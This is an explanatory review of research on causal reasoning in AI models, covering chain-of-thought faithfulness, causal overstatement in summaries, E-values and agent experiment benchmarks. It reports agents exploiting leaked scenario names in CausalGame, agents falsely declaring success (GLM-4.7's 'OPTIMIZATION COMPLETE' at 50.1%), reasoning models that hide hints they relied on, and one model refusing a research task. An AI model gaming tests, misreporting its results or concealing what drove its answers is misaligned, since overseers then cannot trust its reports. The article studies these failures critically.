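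Ríos-García and colleagues had three experts review the labels on 25 traces. The experts agreed with Claude 95.7% of the time and with each other 92.6% of the time. But they judged nearly every label correct, and two people who approve almost everything will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.067, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The experts hardly agreed on which labels were wrong. Checking the links that Claude drew also does little to reveal the ones it missed.

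The three models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all from 2024 or 2025, tested in simple setups with a limit of 20 to 40 model calls per task. Newer models may well do better, but the PECAM1 run suggests that they can still report a problem with the evidence and then ignore that problem when they answer.

In one experiment that didn't depend on labels, the researchers copied steps from an earlier run into an agent's history and let it continue. When they copied nearly all of a failed run, the success rate at identifying molecules and ions fell to 12% or less. On these tasks, the first step or two of a successful run helped little, and agents improved only when given nearly all of it. Agents build on the steps already in their history and have difficulty recovering from a bad start. The copied steps included tool calls and results as well as written reasoning, so the experiment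 can't isolate the effect of the reasoning.

### Whether written reasoning shows what produced an answer

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the reasoning is sensible, readers will assume it produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes faithful reasoning, in which the question affects the answer through the written steps, from unfaithful reasoning, in which the model goes straight from the question to the answer without relying on them.

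One way to detect the shortcut is to plant a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. If the hint changes the model's answer, an honest account of its reasoning should mention the hint. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models that relied on a hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time. But a hint is an unusual kind of influence, and a model may leave it out while still depending on the rest of what it writes.

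Question difficulty also matters. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) read models' answers from the network's internal activity while the models were still writing. On easy questions that mainly required recall, a model often settled on its answer long before the text showed it, and the researchers could cut the reasoning by up to 80% with similar accuracy. On difficult science questions they could cut it by only 30%, and the reasoning looked genuine. Changes of mind in the text, such as "aha" moments, occurred almost only in answers where the internal signal also shifted sharply.

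Even when a chain of reasoning does affect the answer, it is hard to tell which steps matter. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured a step's importance by letting a model continue 50 times from the text before the step and 50 times from the text after it, then comparing how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the setup and would check again, which did not change its chance of reaching its final answer. That chance rose from about 52% to 94% when it later wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A.

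The later remark is more specific, so a careful reader might have guessed that it mattered more. But across many problems, AI judges that read the text were only somewhat better than a simple baseline at finding the important steps. Training a judge for this task helped considerably when the final answer was wrong, but much less when it was right. Du and colleagues used small Qwen3 models, and larger ones may behave differently.

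Researchers disagree about how seriously to take a model's written reasoning. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University compares it to mumbling to jog one's memory, where the words hardly matter. His lab replaced a model's correct reasoning with wrong or irrelevant text, and performance on a formal task did not get worse. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says the company's model reasons "like a human would". Outsiders can't easily settle this for the leading models because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their models' raw reasoning. For one celebrated mathematical proof, OpenAI released a rewritten summary instead.

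Altering the reasoning directly is a complicated test because the model may not carry the change forward, and the same problem applies to altered data. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, had GPT-OSS-20B, a small reasoning model, add three-digit numbers in steps. They then changed a digit partway through, such as "511 + 30" to "611 + 30", and checked whether the next number changed to match. On average, it did so only 39% of the time. Even at the end, where the model only had to copy the sum it had just written, it gave the original sum about half the time.

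The written steps may have had little effect on the answer, or the model may have been using them until the researchers altered them. When the researchers let the model keep writing, it openly corrected the planted error in 73% of the 60 cases they labelled by hand. Changes they made in the network's middle layers usually carried through to the answer, whereas changes in the early layers usually did not. Kang and colleagues infer that the model detects the inconsistency early on and switches to another way of getting the answer.

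Zhang and Li's gene swaps carry the same risk. An agent that finds a muscle marker active in blood-vessel cells may answer from memory, even if it would have relied on the data had the file looked normal. A swap between two coded genes doesn't look odd, and agents followed the reversed evidence in those files 93% of the time.

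## Summaries that turn an association into a cause

A reader who has only a model's summary of a published study can't swap labels or hide names, because both require a data file. The reader has to judge from the text whether a sentence such as "exercise lowers the risk of dementia" is justified. The study may have found only that people who exercise get dementia less often.

### Headlines and summaries

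Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of how often models turn an association into a cause, in *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?* They took 100 abstracts from Spurious Correlations, a website of unrelated quantities that happen to rise and fall together, and asked three models to write a news headline for each. GPT-4o-Mini wrote a causal headline 35% of the time and Gemini-1.5-Pro 34%. Claude-3.5-Sonnet did so least often, at a rate close to the 22% an earlier study found in press releases written by people.

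In a second round, the prompt implied that the abstract had shown cause and effect, and all three models wrote more causal headlines. GPT-4o-Mini had the largest increase, at 17%. Claude still wrote fewer causal headlines than the other two had written without the suggestion.

These rates don't transfer easily to ordinary research. One headline counted as a direct causal claim was "Balloon Boy Meme Blows Up Fiji's Wind Power", a pun that few readers would believe. A false claim about diet and diabetes would be much harder to spot.

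Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, collected 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of papers from leading science and medical journals. They looked for three ways of claiming more than the study did: dropping a limit on who was studied, changing a result from the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation.

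None of the three is itself causal wording, but causal wording can occur alongside them. One abstract reported that each additional healthy factor "was associated with an incrementally lower risk of type 2 diabetes" among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". Peters and Chin-Yee list this as a change of tense, but the model also replaced an association with an effect.

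The table covers 100 medical abstracts and gives the share of texts with at least one broad claim. Only 20% of the original abstracts contained one.

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request that also forbade inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made the summaries worse, for unknown reasons, in every model tested except Claude, whose summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. For full medical articles, the odds of a broad claim were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries experts wrote for other doctors.

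The 89% is not an error rate, however. Changing "coffee did not increase" to "coffee does not increase" counts as making a broader claim, but sometimes the evidence justifies it. Peters and Chin-Yee compared each summary with the original text and did not judge whether the original was right.

A faithful summary can inherit an overstatement from its source. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026) cites manual audits that found spin, which includes unjustified causal language, in 47% to 71% of abstracts for trials that had failed to confirm their hypothesis. People also add overstatements when they pass research on. *Causal language jumps and non-alignments between clinical practice guidelines and original studies* found that 27.2% of statements in diabetes guidelines expressed a stronger or different degree of causation than the studies they cited. Similar overstatements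 may appear in AI research. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) examined 185 claims about the inner workings of models and found that about half could be read as stronger causal claims than the method supported.

### What newer models do when asked for advice

Results from 2026 suggest that newer models can distinguish correlation from causation but often fail to mention the difference. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, wrote six scenarios in which the evidence could not establish a cause. In one, companies that had adopted AI had 15% lower labour costs, but they might also have differed in size and industry. Okumura gave each of four models every scenario ten times with a request to examine the data "from the perspective of causal relationships", and ten times with a request for management advice. A response counted as cautious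 if it named a specific alternative explanation, such as a confounder. In a separate run, Okumura followed the advice with the prompt: "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships."

| Model | Cautious when asked about causes | Cautious when asked for advice | Cautious after the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 17% | 93% |
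| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 17% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 7% | 73% |

Nearly all the cautious advice came from the one scenario in which the user asked "How should we judge this?" In the other five, where the user wanted a proposal or a way to present one, only 1 of 200 responses was cautious. Okumura concludes that the models can give cautious advice, but that the user's wish for practical help suppresses it.

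A simpler explanation is that the models discussed causation when the prompt mentioned it. None of the scenarios included good evidence, so they also can't show whether the models can distinguish good evidence from bad. A model that added the same warning to every answer would score 100%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored the responses, though Okumura's own scores for 50 responses mostly agreed with it. The follow-up prompt is still useful as an easy way to get a list of alternative explanations.

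Writing for a general audience may have a similar effect. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked people and models how best to report a significant finding of medium size. Only 6% of people chose the unqualified "XYZ is an effective treatment", while 64% chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the unqualified version 52% of the time, often on the grounds that it was easier for non-experts to use. DeepSeek-V3.1 mostly chose the same wording as people did, so not all models have this preference.

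Models can also handle causal wording well. *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, an evaluation of an agent that analyzed clinical data, found appropriate causal language in most of the 17 summaries. The best ones stated right beside the result that it did not establish causation.

### Related statements and real explanations

A causal summary often consists of two true statements joined by "because". *CLEAR-3K* (Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar, 2026) used 3,008 school exam questions to test whether models can tell when the second statement explains the first. One question pairs the statement that the cerebellum coordinates movement with the statement that the medulla controls coughing. Both are true and concern the brain, but neither explains the other.

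The researchers tested 21 open models, plus two OpenAI models on a smaller sample. The figures below are for pairs in which both statements are true. The number after each open model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the adjustable values in the network.

| Model | Real explanations accepted | False explanations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 12% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 85% | 64% |
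| Qwen3, 1.7B | 79% | 65% |
| Qwen3, 32B | 85% | 69% |
| Phi-4, 4B | 78% | 65% |
| Phi-4, 14B | 78% | 78% |
| GPT-5-nano | 74% | 80% |
| GPT-5-mini | 88% | 66% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that models go from too sceptical to too permissive as they get larger. This fits the Llama models and the older Qwen2.5 series well, but not Phi-4 or Qwen3. The larger Phi-4 model rejected more false explanations and accepted just as many real ones, and Qwen3 improved on both with size. No model scored above 0.55 on these pairs, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

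To explain the errors, the researchers measured how similar in meaning the two statements in each pair were. Among pairs with no real explanation, the average similarity was 0.571 for those the 14B Phi-4 model wrongly accepted and 0.547 for those it rejected. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that models mistake similarity for causation. But this is a correlation, and the gap is only about a third of the usual spread among pairs. Pairs with a real explanation were also more similar on average, so the model may have been responding to something else that goes along with similarity. A better test would reword the same pairs to share fewer words and see whether the verdicts change. In addition, about a quarter of the questions are mathematical, and a mathematical explanation need not involve a cause. For example, the rule that two angles add up to 180 degrees explains an answer without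 causing anything.

The way people write may also make models permissive about causes. The survey *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) points out that texts often mark causes with words like "therefore" but rarely state that two events are unrelated, so a model trained on them gets few explicit examples of non-causes. The survey also describes Qwen models that refuse to infer a cause even when the text gives enough evidence, possibly because later training rewarded cautious answers.

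### The causal parrots dispute

Researchers disagree about whether a correct causal answer shows that a model understands causes. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) argues that models recite causal knowledge without understanding causes. For example, a language model can learn that altitude lowers temperature from an encyclopedia article, without working out the relationship from measurements taken on many mountains, as a person could.

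Zečević and colleagues start from a theorem that observations cannot settle causal questions without causal assumptions. They point out that text can contain those assumptions, so a model trained only on passively collected text can still give correct causal answers. For example, countries that eat more chocolate win more Nobel prizes per person, probably because wealth raises both. A model trained on text containing this explanation can correctly answer that handing out chocolate would not win a country more Nobel prizes. It has learned which answer usually goes with the question, which they call a "correlation of causal facts". They conjecture that every correct causal answer from a language model arises this way.

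They also concede that proof would require tracing the facts in the training data, which is hardly feasible, so they tested whether models answer causal questions correctly. Given chains such as "A causes B, B causes C", GPT-3 got 45% of questions right, while a program that always answered "yes" would have got 75%. GPT-4 got all of them right, though it may have seen the questions in training.

One of their own results fits poorly with the strict version of the conjecture. GPT-4 correctly answered all six questions about chains of made-up things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg, whose effects no encyclopedia describes. The model may have learned a general pattern for such chains from text, but applying that pattern to new terms goes beyond repeating facts.

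Kıcıman and colleagues (2023) found that GPT models did better than earlier methods on causal questions, including questions about what would have happened if an event had not occurred. Zhao and colleagues object that the test of these what-if questions was simple, because each case had only one premise to reverse. Strong results on familiar subjects show that a model can supply useful causal knowledge, but those results may come from recall.

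Researchers can rule out recall by giving variables names that carry no meaning. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early test of this kind, called Corr2Cause, and Zhang and Li later used coded gene names for the same purpose. Each Corr2Cause question lists every correlation among a few variables with names like A, B and C and states that there are no hidden variables. The model must then decide whether a causal claim necessarily follows.

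Suppose A and B are each correlated with C but not with each other. C can't be their common cause, and neither can cause the other through C, because either would make A and B correlated. So A and B must both cause C. Now suppose all three are correlated, but A and C become independent once B is held constant. A might cause C through B, C might cause A through B, or B might cause both, so it doesn't follow that A causes B.

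Only about 15% of the claims in the test were valid, so Jin and colleagues used the F1 score, which is high only if a model accepts most valid claims and few invalid ones. GPT-4 scored 29 out of 100, compared with 26 for accepting every claim. After training on similar questions, the best model scored 95, but it had learned a good deal about the wording of the test, so its score fell to 55 when the researchers reworded the claims and to 68 when they replaced the letters A, B, C with Z, Y, X.

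In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) improved on the poor early results by dividing the problem into the steps of a standard algorithm and asking about one step at a time. All five models they tested did better, and the improvement held when they changed the names and wording. So at least part of the difficulty was in choosing and following a procedure.

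In practice, someone reading a summary mainly needs to know how new the claim is. A model that repeats the settled view that smoking causes lung cancer is useful even if it doesn't understand what it repeats, and most people learned it from text too. With a new study, there is no settled view to repeat, and an old view can be wrong.

### Checking a causal sentence

The following steps require the original paper but not its data.

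1. Find the study. A reference from the model is only a starting point. In *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models* (2026), between 11% and 58% of the papers that models cited for medical claims were valid, and some of the valid ones did not support the claim.
2. Find the design. The main thing to establish is whether the researchers assigned the treatment at random or recorded what people were already doing.
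3. Work out who was compared with whom, and from what date the researchers counted outcomes.
4. List the common causes that the researchers did not measure. The methods section usually names the ones they adjusted for.
5. Compare the verb with the design. "Reduces", "leads to" and "prevents" claim a cause, whereas "is associated with" and "predicts" do not.

Hedged verbs such as "may reduce" complicate the last step because sources classify them differently. Carro and colleagues treat them as a weaker kind of causal claim. *Who is more likely to make causal claims in observational studies?* groups them with correlational statements, because general readers often can't tell the two apart. It is safer to read "may reduce" as a causal claim that still needs support. The term "risk factor" is also ambiguous. According to *Covariate selection strategies and estimands*, the medical journal *JAMA*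 allows causal language only for randomised trials, but reports of other studies often use "risk factor" in ways that imply a cause.

A causal verb that the study's design doesn't support is a reason to look further, but the claim may still be true. For example, nobody ran a trial that assigned people to smoke, but Cornfield and colleagues could still argue in 1959 that smoking causes lung cancer. If some hidden trait explained why smokers had nine times the risk of nonsmokers, they argued, that trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers, and nobody had found one.

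### Hormone therapy and heart disease

In the 1990s, many doctors believed that hormone therapy after menopause protected women from heart disease. A summary might have read, "Hormone therapy cuts the risk of heart disease by about 40%."

A major source for the claim was the Nurses' Health Study, which followed American nurses through regular questionnaires. In *A Prospective, Observational Study of Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy and Primary Prevention of Cardiovascular Disease*, Grodstein, Manson and colleagues (2000) reported that the risk of a major coronary event among women taking hormones was 0.61 times the risk among women who had never taken them (95% interval 0.52 to 0.71). They had adjusted for age, smoking and other known risks. But the women and their doctors had chosen the treatment, so users may have been wealthier or more careful about their health in ways the questionnaires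 missed. The study therefore could not establish that hormones caused the lower risk, which is what "cuts" implies.

The Women's Health Initiative then ran a randomised trial that assigned 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to oestrogen plus progestin or a placebo. When the investigators stopped it in 2002, after an average of 5.2 years, the hormone group had 1.29 times the placebo group's rate of coronary heart disease (95% interval 1.02 to 1.63). There were about 37 cases a year per 10,000 women in the hormone group, compared with 30 in the placebo group.

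The two studies also differed in the women they included, although many people took the conflicting results as a plain case of confounding. The nurses had mostly started hormones around menopause, whereas many women in the trial were more than ten years past it. *Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy and Risk of Cardiovascular Disease by Age and Years Since Menopause* (Rossouw, Prentice and colleagues, 2007) combined this trial with a companion trial of oestrogen alone and divided the women by time since menopause.

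| Years since menopause | Rate of heart disease with hormones, relative to placebo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 0.76 | 0.50 to 1.16 |
| 10 to 19 | 1.10 | 0.84 to 1.45 |
| 20 or more | 1.28 | 1.03 to 1.58 |

The trend fits the idea that timing matters, but the first interval includes no effect, so these trials did not show that early treatment protects the heart.

Time since starting treatment also matters. If hormones raise the risk soon after a woman starts, comparing current users with never-users will miss part of the harm, because most current users have already come through that period. Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008), in *Observational Studies Analyzed Like Randomized Experiments*, reanalyzed the nurses' data, comparing women who had just started hormones with women who had not. The apparent protection largely disappeared, with a ratio of 0.96 over the whole follow-up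 and 1.42 in the first two years, although both intervals included 1. They concluded that time since menopause and length of follow-up could explain most of the disagreement with the trial.

### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

The E-value expresses Cornfield's argument as a number that a reader can calculate from a published risk ratio. It is the minimum strength with which an unmeasured confounder would have to be associated with both the treatment and the outcome, after adjustment for the measured confounders, to explain the whole result.

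Let *a* be the ratio that links the confounder to the treatment and *b* the ratio that links it to the outcome. Such a confounder can create a risk ratio of at most ab / (a + b − 1). Setting *a* and *b* both equal to E, and the result equal to the observed ratio RR, gives E² = RR(2E − 1), and therefore:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

A risk ratio below 1 has to be inverted before calculating the E-value. A ratio of 0.5 becomes 2, and the E-value is 2 + √2, or about 3.4. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (Xiang, Zhang and Feng, 2026) prints the formula with the absolute value of RR − 1. Without inversion, that version gives exactly 1 for a ratio of 0.5, which would wrongly imply that no confounding is needed to explain the result away. The values in the paper's tables do use the inversion.

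The nurses' ratio of 0.61 inverts to 1.64, which gives an E-value of 2.66. To explain the whole association, a hidden trait such as health-consciousness would have to be at least 2.66 times as common among hormone users and reduce heart disease by at least the same factor. If it were only twice as common among users, it would have to reduce heart disease about 4.5-fold. The end of the interval nearest to 1 is 0.71, which gives an E-value of 2.17.

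These numbers rule out a single weak confounder as the full explanation, but not a strong one or several weaker ones that together reach the required strength. They also don't measure how likely it is that such confounders exist. The E-value doesn't cover selection bias, poor measurement or a difference in who was studied. A reader in 2000 could have calculated an E-value of 2.66, reasonably decided that confounding was unlikely to explain everything, and still been wrong to expect a benefit for a 70-year-old woman.

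Xiang and colleagues gave four models 11 published results without the E-value formula. ChatGPT-5 mini, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro calculated every E-value correctly, while DeepSeek V3 was off by up to 0.23. The models' verdicts on confounding need more care. For a ratio of 0.94, with an E-value of 1.32, Claude judged confounding "highly likely" to explain the result. A low E-value means that a weak confounder would be enough to explain the result, but whether one exists depends on the subject.

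The manager's 30% reduction in resignations is a ratio of 0.7, which has an E-value of 2.2. Seniority could easily be strong enough to explain it. Suppose that 80% of remote workers are senior, compared with 20% of other staff, and that 5% of senior staff and 10% of junior staff resign each year wherever they work. Then 6% of remote workers and 9% of other staff will resign each year. The rate for remote workers is a third lower, even though remote work has no effect.

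## Agents that run experiments and miss the cause

Someone who can run experiments can test whether a hidden trait such as seniority explains a correlation by changing one thing and seeing what happens. Agents that run their own experiments should therefore be harder to fool, provided they choose useful experiments and draw the right conclusions. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), presented at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, tested whether agents do both.

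In each game, the agent designs a drone by deciding how much armour to put on parts such as the engine, wing, cockpit and antenna. It usually starts with records of earlier flights. It can then test up to 200 drones in at most ten batches, changing the design between batches. It learns how many drones came back, but it sees damage only on those that did. Finally, it submits one design and a short report explaining it, and the simulator flies 1,000 drones of that design. Hidden equations determine which drones survive, so the researchers know the true causes.

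### Damaged antennas

In the antenna scenarios, the surviving drones tend to have damaged antennas. A working antenna sends out signals that help the enemy find the drone, so a drone is safer once a storm has broken its antenna. The best design therefore gives the antenna no armour, even though the obvious response to the damage is to protect it.

The game's equations show how armour backfires. An intact antenna has 50 points of strength and adds 75 percentage points to the chance of detection, and a weakened one adds proportionally less. Each unit of armour absorbs 3.5 points of storm damage, up to 80% of the total. Suppose a storm does 60 points of damage:

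| Antenna armour | Damage absorbed | Strength left | Added chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| 10 (the usual starting value) | 35 | 25 | 37.5 points |
| 20 | 48 | 38 | 57 points |

Survivorship bias is selection bias in which the data include only the cases that survived. MBZUAI's *Are frontier LLMs ready to be AI scientists?* (2026), an article from the Abu Dhabi university that led the project, compares the drones to bombers in the Second World War. The bombers needed armour where the returning planes had no bullet holes because, as the statistician Abraham Wald pointed out, planes hit there had not come home. Analysts were tempted to reinforce the areas with the most holes, but a plane could be hit in those areas and keep flying. A survey of current employees has the same gap because it leaves out everyone who resigned.

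Armour over the bombers' holes would have been mostly wasted, but armour on the drone's antenna does harm. The agent can't tell which situation it is in from the survivors alone. Suppose 70% of them have broken antennas. If storms broke 70% of all antennas, the damage made no difference to survival. If storms broke half, drones with broken antennas survived more often, and if storms broke 90%, they survived less often. The agent can't inspect the lost drones, but it can change the armour and count how many drones return.

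One agent, running GPT-OSS-120B, did this well. It raised the antenna's armour to 20, and 6 of 10 drones survived. It then set the armour to zero, and 17 of 20 survived. That difference could easily be chance, but the agent also worked out that the antenna's signal might be attracting attacks. Its final design had a survival rate of 82.5%.

An agent running MiMo-V2-Flash started from records in which every hit had happened in light wind, a clue that storms were somehow protecting the drones. It decided that the antenna was too weak and tripled its armour from 5 to 15. Only 9 of 20 drones survived, so it added armour to the camera and gun, and 12 of 30 survived. It never tried setting the antenna's armour to zero, and its final design scored 53.2%. Both agents ran experiments and got a surprising result, but only the other one questioned whether the antenna was worth protecting.

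### Low altitude

In the low-altitude scenarios, drones that fly low fail more often because of a confounder. The zone where a drone flies determines both its altitude and how much electromagnetic interference it meets. The interference cuts off communication, and altitude itself has no effect. The correlation suggests a better engine to take the drones higher, but that would not prevent the failures.

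Chen and colleagues modelled this on a mistake by William Farr, who found in the 1850s that cholera death rates in London fell as elevation rose. Farr concluded that altitude protected people, but the lower districts had contaminated water, and moving uphill would not have helped a family that kept drinking it.

The best drone has a moderately strong shield and a signal filter, which together remove 92.5% of the interference. At an interference level of 0.6, an unprotected drone has a 75% chance of failing under the game's equations. With the shield and filter, the level drops to 0.045, too low to cause any failures.

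### How the agents did

Chen and colleagues tested 30 models on 14 scenarios, most of them variants of these two. In most scenarios, an agent wins if at least 75% of its final drones survive.

| Design chosen by | Average survival |
|---|---|
| Nobody (starting design unchanged) | 49.0% |
| Random choice of armour | 52.0% |
| Maximum armour on everything | 52.7% |
| A model that analyses ten random batches | 57.5% |
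| Weakest agent (Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) | 49.5% |
| Best agent (Claude Opus 4.5) | 68.0% |
| The researchers, from the hidden equations | 78% to 85% |

MBZUAI says all the agents fell between 59% and 68%, but in the paper's results seven of the 30 fell below that range. No agent won more than six scenarios.

The averages make the best agents look worse than they were in most scenarios. In two scenarios, conditions change between the tests and the final flight, and average survival was only 25% and 33%. The published prompt doesn't warn of any change, so good causal reasoning alone probably wouldn't have been enough. Without those two scenarios, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 74.4%, just under the threshold. It averaged 79% in the antenna scenarios and 70% in the low-altitude ones. The stated optimum isn't always a true maximum, since Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 92.6% in one antenna scenario.

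To measure the effect of selection bias, Chen and colleagues compared the basic antenna and low-altitude scenarios with versions that used balanced samples. Average survival rose from 63.8% to 72.5% with balanced samples. The best designs for these scenarios average about 81%, so selection bias accounts for roughly half of the agents' shortfall, and the rest remained even when the samples were balanced.

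Some agents found a good design and then abandoned it. In about 10% of antenna runs, an agent tested antenna armour of 5 or less but submitted a design with 10 or more. In one of these runs, Claude Opus 4.5 did this after a low-armour design had achieved 70% survival.

### Why the report has its own grade

An agent can choose a winning design without understanding why it works. Maximum armour on everything wins four of the six low-altitude scenarios in which conditions stay the same, with about 78% survival, because a full-strength shield alone removes 75% of the interference. The agents averaged between 60% and 71% in those six scenarios, so many would have done better using maximum armour without experimenting. In early runs, some agents found the scenario's name in the software, which contained hints such as "trap" and "env_shift". Access to the name raised survival in the affected runs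 by an average of 18.5 points, and the researchers then hid it.

Chen and colleagues therefore had three language models mark each report against a description of the true mechanism. Eleven of the 16 marks were for causal reasoning, which meant identifying the mechanism, recognising the false lead, and explaining the steps in between. On each of these criteria, about nine in ten reports got no marks and only 5% to 7% got full marks, compared with 43% for "experimental design".

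That contrast is less damning than it sounds, because agents could earn the experimental-design mark by citing specific figures in support of a conclusion, even if their experiments were poorly chosen. The agents cited many numbers in their reports but rarely explained them correctly. Some of the zeros were also due to poor marking. In one published example, a marker gave no credit on the two main causal criteria because it had not received the description of the true mechanism. An agent could also lose marks if it worked out the cause but left it out of its final report.

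Still, the causal marks seem to measure something useful. Among designs with 75% to 85% survival in testing, those from agents with good causal explanations did 3 points better in the final flight than in the tests, while those from other agents did 4.5 points worse. A design may come out ahead in a batch of 20 drones by luck, but an agent that knows why it works has another reason to choose it.

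The agents' own verdicts were less useful. In 39 runs, they declared success for designs that scored well below the threshold. One agent, running GLM-4.7, announced "OPTIMIZATION COMPLETE" for a design that scored 50.1%.

### Causal reasoning or one kind of puzzle

Models' scores in CausalGame correlate only weakly with their scores on other benchmarks. The strongest correlation was 0.48, with a test of factual knowledge, and those with tests of coding, reasoning and other skills were all below 0.35. MBZUAI concludes that causal thinking is a relatively independent ability. But the correlations would be just as weak if the game measured only skill at designing these drones.

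Noise weakens correlations too. An early leaderboard from Chen and colleagues put DeepSeek V4 Pro first with 70.9%, but in the published results it scored 64.6%, behind nine other models. Models' scores as agents correlated at 0.65 with their scores when they wrote code from a single prompt. If noise alone kept this figure below 1, correcting for it would raise a correlation of 0.35 to about 0.43 (0.35 ÷ √0.65), which is still weak. So the game probably measures something that other tests miss, but the 0.65 comes from the same 14 scenarios, so it can't be evidence that the skill extends beyond them.

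A better check is to test agents in other hidden worlds. *A scalable environment for interactive causal discovery*, which describes the simulated laboratory CausaLab, reports that agents can predict the right answer while getting the mechanism wrong, and that they stop experimenting too early.

### Repairing systems with newer models

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on a wider range of causal problems. In each test, the output of a system such as a greenhouse or a data centre has dropped, and the agent has 15 experiments to find out why. It can adjust about 25 controls, only some of which act on the cause. The researchers assigned the controls' causal roles at random, so knowing about greenhouses helps little. The 54 test worlds cover nine types of problem, including confounding, selection, and a control that improves the reported output without improving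 the true output.

The agent recommends a fix, and the simulator calculates how much of the possible improvement it achieves:

share recovered = (output with the agent's fix − output with no fix) ÷ (output with the best fix − output with no fix)

A fix passes if it achieves at least 90% of the improvement that the best fix would. If output is 60 with no fix and 100 with the best one, the agent's fix has to reach 96. For its explanation to pass, the agent must identify the signal that marks the hidden cause, the misleading signals, and the direction in which each important control works. Averaged over three runs, GPT-6 Astra passed on both the fix and the explanation in 43% of worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%.

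The first run of each model shows where investigations broke down.

| Share of worlds in which the agent | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | All 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed an important control on its own | 94% | 91% | 59% | 55% |
| Also tried it in the helpful direction | 89% | 87% | 44% | 49% |
| Tested a fix that works | 50% | 44% | 39% | 20% |
| Recommended a fix that works | 50% | 50% | 39% | 20% |
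| Also explained the cause | 41% | 43% | 17% | 11% |

The GPT-6 models usually tested the right control but often missed the right dose or a second control that also had to change. Opus often failed to isolate an important control. Agents that had tested a working fix recommended it 95% of the time, but only 55% of the working fixes came with a correct explanation. When two independent causes had each reduced output, no model repaired more than 6% of the worlds.

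A simple program repaired 51% of the worlds, almost matching the best agent, GPT-6 Astra, at 53%. The program measured the system once, ranked the controls by their correlation with output, and then tested them, though it was poor at explaining the cause. Correlation can be a sensible guide to what to test first, as long as the conclusion rests on the experiment. The program also had the advantage of remembering all its data, while the agents had to rely on their own notes. With its full history available, GPT-6 Astra both fixed and explained 56% of the worlds, up from 41% in its first run.

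Answering a causal question and knowing which one to ask seem to be partly separate abilities. In another part of ACED, the question tells the agent which causal comparison or decision to make. Gemini 3.1 Pro got up to 90% of the main questions in this part right, but it fixed and explained fewer than 4% of the broken systems. GPT-6 Astra, the best at repairs, got between 41% and 77% of the same questions right, depending on how the researchers set up the agent, though a limit of four turns may have lowered its scores.

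### Beating experts at AI research

Claude Opus 5.5 looks much stronger in *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026). *TasteVal* gave models and 24 human experts open-ended AI research tasks, such as improving the data used to train a model. Each model or expert decided which experiments to run, and a separate AI agent wrote the code. Each had 40 hours of computing time on one H100, a processor widely used for AI.

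Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing time models and experts needed to reach the same score. If the best expert attempt took 40 hours and a model took 20, the model was twice as efficient. Across the seven tasks it attempted, Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each task (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). It refused the eighth task.

The same model explained and fixed only 17% of the broken systems in ACED, so the model's age can't explain the contrast. The contrast is partly due to the tests' different standards. TasteVal compares the model with people, whereas ACED and CausalGame compare agents with the best possible answer or with simple programs. An agent could fall well short of the best answer and still do better than a human expert.

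The TasteVal tasks also provide a clear, reliable score after each attempt. By contrast, if a drone design has a true survival rate of 70%, the rate observed in a batch of 20 will typically be off by about 10 points, which makes it hard to tell a good design from a mediocre one. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score and the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of Opus 5.0, an earlier model, fell from 1.12 times the expert level to 0.54. Opus 4.5's efficiency fell by a similar proportion. Neither drop was statistically significant, and the experts could still see the score.

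Background knowledge helps in AI research too. Most of the stronger submissions combined published methods, and none of the 540 that the researchers had a model classify contained a truly new component. ACED assigns causal roles at random, so background knowledge doesn't help there.

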